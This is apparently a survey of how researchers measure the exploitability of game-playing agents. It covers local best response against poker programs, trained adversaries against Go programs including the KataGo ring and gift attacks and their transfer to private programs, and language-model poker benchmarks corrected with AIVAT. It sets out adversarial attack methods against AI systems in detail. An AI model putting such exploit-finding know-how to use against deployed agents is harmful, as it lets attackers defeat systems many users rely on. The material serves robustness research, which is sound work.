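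Lisý and Bowling first tested LBR on an agent that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three quarters of the time, so the average profit per hand is a quarter of the stack, or 50 big blinds with the usual stack of 200. LBR won only 34 because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead, even with several cards still to come. It won 49 when it could only check or call in the first two betting rounds, and nothing when it could only fold or call throughout the hand.

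### What it won from the no-limit programs

Their real targets included Hyperborean 2014, a competition program from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 competition. All of them used strategies computed in abstractions that merged similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They also tested a very large program called Full Cards, which distinguished every hand but whose strategy was computed using only pot-sized and all-in bets. It played with 100 big blinds instead of 200.

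Around the same time, Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR on DeepStack, which instead recomputes its strategy from the current situation at every turn, so it never has to treat an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one. DeepStack had just beaten 33 professionals by about 49 bb/100 over 44,852 hands.

The table gives LBR's winnings in bb/100. An agent that folds every hand loses 75.

| Bets LBR could make | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
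|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 72.1 | 52.2 | 40.7 | −42.4 | −42.8 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 385.2 | 402.0 | 259.7 | −53.6 | −38.3 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 57.4 | 76.3 | 242.9 | 160.7 | not reported |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 467.5 | 376.3 | 330.2 | 240.3 | −77.5 |

LBR is a short program that looks one move ahead. At its best settings, it won more than four times as much from each competition program as it could have won from an agent that folded every hand. These programs came out of years of competition and were nearly equal against each other, with less than 2.4 bb/100 separating the top three in their 2016 matches.

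Most of the loss came from how the programs grouped hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the loss to "the translation issue", the errors a program makes when it replaces an unfamiliar bet with the nearest one it has planned for. These errors explain Full Cards' result, but they explain the competition programs' losses less well. LBR won 385 bb/100 from Hyperborean and 402 bb/100 from Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which such programs almost always plan for. When Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bets in Hyperborean's abstraction, it won 478.9 bb/100, and it won no more when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

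The results do not settle which program was more exploitable. LBR showed only that Slumbot could lose at least 402 bb/100 and Act1 at least 330, and a better attacker might win 500 from Act1. A large gap under the same attack is some evidence, but Lisý and Bowling say only that the program with the better result is likely to be closer to equilibrium. They nevertheless call Act1 the least exploitable program in their tests, and Moravčík and colleagues also treat it as less exploitable than Slumbot.

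Full Cards best shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. An exact best response limited to Full Cards' own small set of bets would win 9 bb/100 against it, but LBR, limited to the same bets, lost 53.6 bb/100. When LBR could use bet sizes outside that set, it won 240.3 bb/100, and just five of those sizes (the minimum bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in) were enough to win 184.9 bb/100.

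DeepStack's first two results look almost the same as those of Full Cards, but they differ in the last row, where unfamiliar bet sizes only made LBR lose faster to DeepStack. Moravčík and colleagues also let LBR choose among the 56 sizes right after the first three shared cards, when DeepStack depends most on a neural network's estimates of how the hand will go, and LBR lost 60.2 bb/100. They reported a lower bound of zero on DeepStack's exploitability and wrote that the tests "do not prove that DeepStack is flawless". The tests do show that DeepStack lacks the flaws that LBR exploited in the older programs, or at least that an attacker would need to look further ahead to use them.

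### Training an opponent

LBR assumes that the attacker will check and call for the rest of the hand. This is a reasonable approximation in poker, but it has no obvious equivalent in Go or in a negotiation. Timbers and colleagues wanted an attacker that would work in many games, so they replaced the poker rule with a neural network that learns to estimate the value of positions.

As in the exact calculation, fixing the agent's strategy leaves the opponent with a one-player problem. Timbers and colleagues wrote a program to solve it, ISMCTS-BR, which combines tree search with a learned network. On its turn, the program guesses the hidden information, drawing from the exact probabilities that follow from the agent's strategy, and simulates a possible continuation. At its own turns in the simulation, it favours moves that have done well, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.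 At the agent's turns, it draws a move from the agent's strategy. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the final result. After many simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

Training then adjusts the network to predict both the outcome of the game and the choices the search made. For one position, the quantity that training reduces is

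$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $v$ the network's prediction of it, $q_a$ is the share of simulations that tried action $a$ and $p_a$ the network's prediction of that share. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. As the predictions improve, so does the search, and the better search gives the network better examples to learn from. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's AI chips to play games and four more to train the network.

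In small games, the trained opponent won nearly as much as an exact best response would. Against random play, it won 98% of the best-response value in Leduc poker and 95–97% in three versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. Against rough equilibrium strategies from ten iterations of a CFR-type solver, it won 94.9–99.9% of that value in Goofspiel and on four small maps of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player.

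Limit hold'em is large, but researchers know the exact exploitability of simple agents in it, so it allows a fair comparison with LBR. The amounts below are in bb/100 and are half the NashConv values that Timbers and colleagues report.

| Agent | Trained opponent | Local best response | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Always call | 113.5 | 115.5 | 116.5 |
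| Random play | 398.0 | 284.5 | 440.0 |

LBR does slightly better against the agent that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is true there. The assumption is false against random play, where LBR misses about a third of the available winnings. The trained opponent misses a tenth, even though the random agent has no strategy.

In no-limit hold'em, the learned method did better against simple agents than against a real program. It won 47.9 big blinds a hand against an agent that calls half the time and raises half the time, while LBR won at most 24.4. Against a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot, it won 125.9 bb/100. LBR won only 52.2 and 76.3 when it could act in every round, but 402.0 when its designers made it wait until the last two rounds. Knowing that it pays to let the pot grow before attacking helped more than all the training. LBR, which is older and needs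 much less computation, therefore still gave the best lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability.

### How a Go program went from safe to beaten

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs that they had trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. They used the standard recipe for one and changed how the other's network learned to judge positions. The modified program was clearly stronger in direct play, losing only 23% of its games against the standard one. The trained opponent won about 20% of its games against the standard program and about 40% against the modified one, so Timbers and colleagues concluded that the weaker program was less exploitable.

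The win rates don't support that conclusion. If each side plays black half the time, an optimal player would win half its games against another optimal player, so an opponent that wins 20% or 40% has not shown that either program is exploitable. It may have had more trouble learning to play against one program than against the other.

Changing the order of training produced a much stronger result. The opponent first learned to beat AlphaZero when AlphaZero ran one simulation per move, then trained against versions that ran 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. At the end it won around 90% of its games. The Go programs were the same as in the first experiment, so anyone who had stopped there would have had no evidence that they were exploitable. Other researchers later trained attackers that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

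The learning curve also shows how quickly an opponent can learn to exploit an agent. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared an agent that always folds with one playing the strategy the CFR-type solver produced after seven iterations. The two agents have almost equal exact exploitability (1.00 and 1.01), but the trained opponent took longer to learn to exploit the solver's strategy. That difference may well matter to a developer if real opponents will have little time to practise. It also means that two equally exploitable agents can get different scores from an attacker that stops training early.

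### Budget, starting point and access

Attacks on the card-game agent ByteRL show how strongly the attacker's training affects the result. ByteRL won the 2022 competition in Legends of Code and Magic, a game for AI research in which each player drafts a deck of 30 cards and then fights with it. It also beat a top-10 Hearthstone player from China. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked it using only the moves it made. They recorded more than 125,000 matches between two copies of ByteRL and trained a network to imitate its play in the fighting stage. The imitation won 42.4% of its matches against the original. They then improved the imitation with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and compared it with opponents trained from scratch. ByteRL drafted the decks for both sides.

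The full game generates a new pool of cards for every match. Haluška and Schmid fixed the number of pools to control the difficulty. The table gives the attackers' average win rates against ByteRL.

| Number of card pools | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from the imitation | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| Started from nothing | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

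With 1,024 pools, the attacker that started from scratch lost more often than it won, and the one that started from the imitation was slightly ahead. That lead is uncertain because it comes from 500 test matches, where luck could move the figure by about four points either way.

The falling numbers reflect the attackers' limits more than ByteRL's strength, since ByteRL was the same program throughout. A real best response would play as well with every pool as a specialist plays with its 32 decks. If those 32 are typical, ByteRL's fighting stage is about as weak in the full game as the left-hand column suggests, and the attackers' training ended before they learned to play well with so many decks. Some of the higher figures are probably too low as well, since training stopped once an attacker's average win rate over five test rounds passed 75%.

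LBR and ISMCTS-BR both use the agent's action probabilities to infer what information it may be hiding. If the agent returns only moves, Timbers and colleagues suggest querying it many times in the same situation, or training a copy of it, as Haluška and Schmid did. A poor estimate or copy weakens the attack, but the attacker's average winnings against the real agent still give a lower bound on its exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tried something similar on a version of Full Cards that used randomness to handle unfamiliar bets. They estimated its probabilities from 10 samples per situation, and LBR still won 198 bb/100. They drew a separate sample for the agent's actual move, so that the estimate gave LBR no information about that move that a real opponent would lack.

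The choice of allowed actions can matter as much as access. Timbers and colleagues cite an LBR test of a single poker agent in which the result ranged from a loss of 86.7 bb/100 to a win of 4.6, depending only on which bets LBR could make. More options don't always help, as the results for Hyperborean and Slumbot show, but too few can hide even a trivial weakness. Against the agent that always folds, LBR won 75 bb/100 when LBR could bet but only 25 when it couldn't, because that agent checks if nobody bets.

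Researchers have responded by trying several attackers. *FightLadder* (2024) trained PPO opponents against fixed agents for the video game Street Fighter and also had people look for exploits. It concluded that agents that resist either kind of attacker are hard to train with existing methods. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers systems of up to thousands of agents, trains three opponents by different methods, gives each 50,000 practice games and takes the highest score. It calls this score "estimated exploitability" and describes it as a lower bound. The highest of three noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, so the bound should come from a fresh set of games played by the winning attacker.

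All these figures apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player throws rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best reply is always to play paper. If the player shifts one percentage point from rock to scissors, the best reply is always to play rock, and always playing paper loses on average. An attacker trained on last month's agent can therefore fail against this month's even if the agent is no harder to exploit.

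*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains agents directly to be less exploitable. A single opponent had to relearn its reply each time the agent's strategy changed, so the paper tried two alternatives. One was a network that takes the agent's whole strategy as input and produces a reply to it. The other was a group of opponents that could each specialise in a different kind of play. The agent trained to reduce what these opponents won, while they trained to increase it. This kind of training can produce better agents, but the agent must then be tested against a new attacker, because the failure of an attacker it trained against is not independent evidence of safety.

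### Liar's Poker and a falling score

A more recent test followed an agent through its training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built Solly, an agent that plays a reduced version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player receives three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must either raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can raise once more or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and loses one unit to each if it is wrong.

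Solly learned by playing itself. In the two-player game, it was about level with experienced human players, winning 48 of 100 hands. It also won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two older OpenAI language models. Dewey and colleagues then trained an opponent specifically to beat Solly, and over 1,000 hands it won 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. The humans had played too few hands to find such a weakness reliably, and the language models had apparently not looked for one. The researchers interpreted the models' reasoning as calculating odds from their own digits and taking bids at face value.

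For the three-player game, researchers saved copies of Solly at different points in its training and trained new opponents against each copy, one for every seat. Each opponent trained for a million steps against two identical copies of Solly. The opponents won about 1 unit a round against a copy with only 10,000 steps of training and about 0.25 against the later copies, where the seat made little difference. A player who won every round with a correct bid would earn 2. Three copies of Solly playing one another average zero across the seats, so 0.25 is also what a player would gain by switching from Solly's strategy to the trained opponent's.

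The fall from 1 to 0.25 is good evidence that training removed weaknesses that a simple learner can find, but it doesn't measure how safe Solly had become. Every point on the curve is a lower bound, as Dewey and colleagues say, so the true figure could have fallen more slowly than the bound did. All the opponents had the same budget, while Solly's play presumably became more complicated as it learned. The two Leduc agents with equal exploitability show how a fixed budget can make the more complicated one look safer.

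Dewey and colleagues checked whether the opponent's network was too small. An opponent with hidden layers four times as large won no more, so network size was probably not the limit. They report no comparable check with a different learning method, a search, or a much longer run. In Go, the longer, staged run turned a losing attacker into a winning one. The 0.25 figure is also not small, since it is an eighth of the most that any player could win.

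The best way to check an attacker is to run it in games where exploitability can be computed exactly. Until recently that mostly meant games like Leduc poker, which Rudolph and colleagues argue are a poor guide to large games. In a tiny game, a learner meets the same few situations repeatedly and can get each one almost exactly right, whereas in a large game it has to handle situations it has never seen. Their 2025 software computes exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states, in 30 to 90 seconds each on an ordinary computer. If an attacker recovered nearly all of the true exploitability in those games, a low score in a larger game would be easier to believe, but the score still would not be an upper bound.

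## Adversaries trained to beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though beginners can beat that opponent. Some of the same researchers later tested whether the weakness could be fixed. Their results show that a superhuman program can still lose most of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, and how much computing it takes to find such an exploit.

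In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Either player can pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by playing itself. It combines a tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network available in mid-2022. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and surpasses the best humans at about 128 visits.

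### How the adversary learned

KataGo stayed frozen throughout the attack. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Before each move, it ran a search of 600 visits. In that search, it took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own frozen network, as the trained opponent in the AlphaZero experiments did with its target. This treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search for each reply, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

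Training again went in stages, this time starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and ending with the latest one at 131,072 visits.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It let KataGo get so far ahead that KataGo passed, then passed as well, ending the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, areas that still contained enemy stones did not count as KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

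### A ring of stones

The new adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo is likely to surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

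David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs misjudge groups of stones that connect to themselves in a ring. These groups are very rare in normal play, so a program that trains against itself hardly ever encounters one. Wang and colleagues found a position from a real game where changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and barely affected the score, but greatly changed the network's evaluation.

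More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures could be off by 10 to 12 points either way. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo, searching a million visits, missed its last chance to win. With a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

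If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players alternate colours, the value of the game is zero. The adversary's 97.3% win rate then means that the Go program's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a beginner, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo, which may have caused some of its losses. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats beginners, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

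Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and others have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is private.

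### What it cost to find

By exploitability alone, KataGo without search is about as bad as the always-resigning program mentioned earlier, although beating that program takes no effort.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, turn that effort into a measure. For a program with strategy $\pi$, it is the least computing needed to train an adversary $\pi'$ that wins at least a share $q$ of its games, using no more computing per move than the program does:

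$$C_q(\pi) = \min \{\, \text{training cost of } \pi' : \Pr(\pi' \text{ beats } \pi) \ge q \,\}.$$

The cost of any successful attack is an upper bound on this cost, because a cheaper attack may exist. For $q = 1/2$, the program's own training cost is also an upper bound, since an equally good program would win half its games. An attack is therefore interesting when it costs much less than training the program did or wins much more than half its games.

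Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for 2,223 chip-days (days of work by one V100, an older AI chip), which they estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 chip-days, which lowers the adversary's figure to about 10%. The adversary was winning most of its games before its training ended. Against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it won 65% after 750 chip-days and 94% after 1,206.

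After around 164 chip-days of training, however, the adversary could beat KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. A useful report therefore shows how the adversary's win rate changes with more training and with more search by the program, rather than giving a single win rate. It also states how many queries the adversary made to the program.

Tseng and colleagues compare that last change with a baseline in which the program plays a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If the program needs much more extra search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy, search does little to repair the weakness. None of the defended programs they tested did well by this standard against the strongest adversaries.

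### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions containing rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks dating from December 2023 and May 2024.

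The researchers designed another defence themselves. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a program from scratch using a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and Wu thought this might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The transformer program won two of three games against professionals.

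The table includes the undefended 2022 network for comparison. Training cost is the compute used to train the adversary, as a percentage of the compute used to train the program it attacks. It includes the compute for any earlier adversary that the new one started from. A dash means that the paper's main results give no figure.

| Program | Adversary | Training cost | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
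|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New, from an early version of the original | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
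| After nine rounds | New, from the finished original | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer | Ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, leads KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move, so a group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo lost 91% of these games at 512 visits, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. The attack's success rate drops quickly beyond about 1,000 visits, because KataGo then detects the trap.

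The transformer program was also vulnerable to rings. In one position on a small board, Black was winning but the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play contributes, although they did not test a program trained in another way. The 467% in the table is high mostly because the transformer program had little training. Adapting the original adversary to this program took 409 chip-days, less than the 563 used to train the program itself.

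As in the first AlphaZero experiment, a win rate below one half, such as 42%, gives no positive lower bound on exploitability. Even the 59% win rate against the nine-round program is lower than the 66% that the undefended 2022 KataGo achieves against it simply by being slightly stronger. The ring attacks are still evidence of a serious fault, because they work by inducing mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Tseng and colleagues test for this separately. A program fails their test if a person of ordinary skill could take over at the critical moment and reliably save the game, and every program they tested failed.

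### Why a repaired program needs a new attack

After each change to KataGo, the old adversary stopped working and a new one succeeded.

| Change to KataGo | Old adversary, before | Old adversary, after | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Ring positions in training, from December 2022 | 97% | 0% | 47% |
| Positions from newer attacks, February 2024 | 65% | 3% | 75% |

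KataGo played without search in the first row and with 4,096 visits in the others, except that the 0% in the second row comes from games with less search, which should have helped the adversary. A fixed set of known attacks can produce only the first two columns, so testing with one would have made every repair look nearly complete.

Over the experiment's nine rounds, training KataGo to resist the adversaries took 282 chip-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. KataGo could learn to resist a particular attack with relatively little computation, but the resistance did not carry over well to slightly different rings of stones, even though a person who can defend against one of these rings can defend against them all.

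*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original 2023 adversary beat an ordinary convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. Each network played 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring pattern. The mixed network also judged the rings more accurately, so it seems to have learned something useful about them. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary, and KataGo's later networks still lost to newer adversaries even though the 2023 one almost never beat them.

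A new attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of Tseng and colleagues' work, the adversaries did poorly against KataGo when it searched with as few as 16 visits. The ninth-round adversary later beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds, so the earlier failures did not show that those versions were safe.

Estimates of the compute needed are just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues had guessed that a win rate above 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 chip-days. Tseng and colleagues reached 75% against the May 2024 network, which had almost five times as much training on ring positions, by training an existing adversary for only 293 more chip-days. The resulting adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the one trained specifically against that network won 27%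 after 1,098 additional chip-days.

### How much access an attacker needs

These attacks depended on extensive access to KataGo. The original adversary trained on about a million games, and roughly half of the 600 visits in each search queried KataGo's network. Assuming 100 moves by the adversary per game, that is about 30 billion queries. KataGo also stayed the same while the adversary trained. The owner of a private program could limit queries, hide the move probabilities and change the program regularly. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did.

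This is a good reason not to treat the win rates as forecasts of what an ordinary opponent will do, but it is a weaker defence once someone has found an exploit. Pelrine needed only game records and the skill to follow them, with no queries during play, and the attack worked on programs whose networks Pelrine had never examined. An attacker can therefore practise on a public program and use what it learns against a private one. The trained adversaries also needed less search in play than in training. Against the defended program at 512 visits, the gift adversary and the two new adversaries from the nine-round test won 55–91% of their games when they used 64 visits, and 13–29% when they used none.

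Changing the program interferes with particular attacks. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer program, even when they searched with only four visits. When Wang and colleagues retrained their original adversary to beat the May 2023 network, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. Frequent updates could force an attacker to keep retraining. But the weakness to rings lasted through nearly two years of updates, including many that Wu had designed to remove it. Tseng and colleagues suggest using a program that adapts while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test one.

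The access objection is weakest for an agent that a company deploys unchanged to many users, since any of them may be able to practise against it and an exploit that works on one copy works on the rest. If an attack costs $C$ to find and gains $g$ per use, the attacker breaks even after $C/g$ uses, so a cost that would deter attacks on a single private agent may be trivial when there are a million copies. Query limits can raise $C$, but they have to apply to all the attacker's accounts combined, and they don't prevent the use of an exploit that is already published.

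## Testing agents against a near-equilibrium poker opponent

Each new agent needs a new attacker, and language models are expensive to practise against. In a test by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.3 cost 21 cents a hand, so a million practice hands would cost over $200,000. A cheaper test is to have the model play a few thousand hands against a fixed program close to equilibrium and measure how much it loses. The program's long-run winnings are a lower bound on the model's exploitability, as any opponent's would be.

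### How many hands it takes

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the result of one hand, in big blinds. After $n$ independent hands, the standard error of the measured win rate, in bb/100, is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{100\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. If two agents each play $n$ hands against the same program, the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. A difference of $d$ bb/100 therefore reaches its own 95% margin only when

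$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{196\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a no-limit hold'em program play a million hands against itself. The standard deviation of its winnings was about 26 chips a hand, or 13 big blinds. Their method for removing luck, described below, cut it to about 4 big blinds. The table applies the formula to both figures.

| True difference (bb/100) | Hands per agent, raw results | Hands per agent, luck removed |
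|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32,400 | 3,150 |
| 10 | 129,000 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 518,000 | 50,400 |
| 2 | 3,240,000 | 315,000 |

Even with this many hands, a test would miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of tests takes roughly twice as many hands.

In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days and won by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin between good players. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 95% margin of error of 9 bb/100 for 80,000 hands with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent played a million hands against Slumbot and won 3.3 bb/100, with a reported uncertainty of 1.9.

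Some tests of language models use far fewer hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) tested each model over 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged +154 bb/100, and GPT-5 averaged −73 bb/100. The margin of error over 100 hands is about ±250 bb/100, so these results do not show which model plays better.

### Taking the luck out

One remedy is to play every deal twice with the seats swapped, as in the Cepheus matches, which cancels much of the luck of the cards. The two hands still diverge once the agents act differently, and duplicate deals don't remove the luck in the players' own random choices, such as a bluff that runs into a strong hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used duplicate deals in Game Arena, and their 95% margins of error still ranged from about 4 to 12 bb/100 after 180,000 hands per model.

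AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes more luck by using what the evaluator knows about the game. The evaluator knows the probability of every card, and also the probability of every action by a player whose strategy is available. At each such event, let $p(a)$ be the probability of outcome $a$ and $u(a)$ a rough estimate of what the hand is then worth to the agent. If the outcome was $a_o$, AIVAT adds this correction to the agent's result:

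$$k = \sum_a p(a)\,u(a) - u(a_o).$$

The correction is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Suppose the near-equilibrium program bets 25% of the time at some point and otherwise checks. The agent loses 8 big blinds after a bet and wins 2 after a check, but the evaluator's estimates are −6 and +2.

| Program's action | Probability | Agent's result | Estimate | Correction | Corrected result |
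|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 25% | −8 | −6 | +6 | −2 |
| Check | 75% | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average result is still −0.5, while the standard deviation falls from 4.3 to 0.9. The estimate for a bet was wrong by 2 big blinds, and this left some luck in the results without shifting their average. In general,

$$\sum_{a_o} p(a_o)\Big[\sum_a p(a)u(a) - u(a_o)\Big] = 0$$

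whatever the estimates are, as long as the probabilities are right. Terrible estimates would make the results noisier but would not favour either player. Estimates of +6 after a bet and −2 after a check, for instance, would raise the standard deviation to 7.8 and leave the average at −0.5. An agent also can't improve its expected score by playing to suit the correction.

AIVAT removes further luck by averaging the result over all the private cards the known player could have held, weighting each possible hand by how likely that player was to be dealt it and then bet as they did. It can do this because the other player couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way against any of them.

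Correcting only for the luck of the cards cut the standard deviation by 18% in the no-limit experiment. Adding the average over private cards brought the cut to 38%, and full AIVAT reached 69%, even with crude estimates from a much smaller version of the game. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so full AIVAT needs roughly a tenth as many hands as no correction. In *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), the method reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 across 15 language-model agents and 71,439 hands, or about a sevenfold cut in standard deviation.

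AIVAT suits language models because it needs only one player's strategy. The tester can use the fixed program's action probabilities and treat the model's as unknown. When two language models play each other, neither player's probabilities are available, so AIVAT can correct only for luck in the cards.

The evaluator must fix the estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead chose estimates to minimise the variance in 10,000 hands that the six-player poker program Pluribus had already played against professionals. This made every player appear to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings must be another's losses. With other choices, they could make the same player a statistically significant winner or loser. Used properly, the correction can still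 reverse a result. Pluribus lost chips overall in that experiment but was ahead after the AIVAT correction.

Stopping a match when the score looks good can also lead testers to report a difference that doesn't exist. In a simulated leaderboard by Li and colleagues, testers who watched an ordinary 95% interval and stopped at the first favourable moment claimed a difference 61% of the time when there was none. Their remedy is a wider interval that remains valid however often the tester checks it. Fixing the number of hands in advance also avoids the problem.

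### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

Provost and colleagues built their March 2026 benchmark around GTO Wizard AI, a program that computes its strategy during play. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. The researchers describe its exploitability as close to zero, although nobody can calculate the exact figure in full no-limit hold'em.

Each language model played 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools. The prompt described the cards and betting in text, named the opponent, and asked for an action and a short reason. The benchmark corrected the results with AIVAT.

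| Agent | Result (bb/100) | 95% margin | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | ±7.6 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 | $323 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 | $142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 | $177 |
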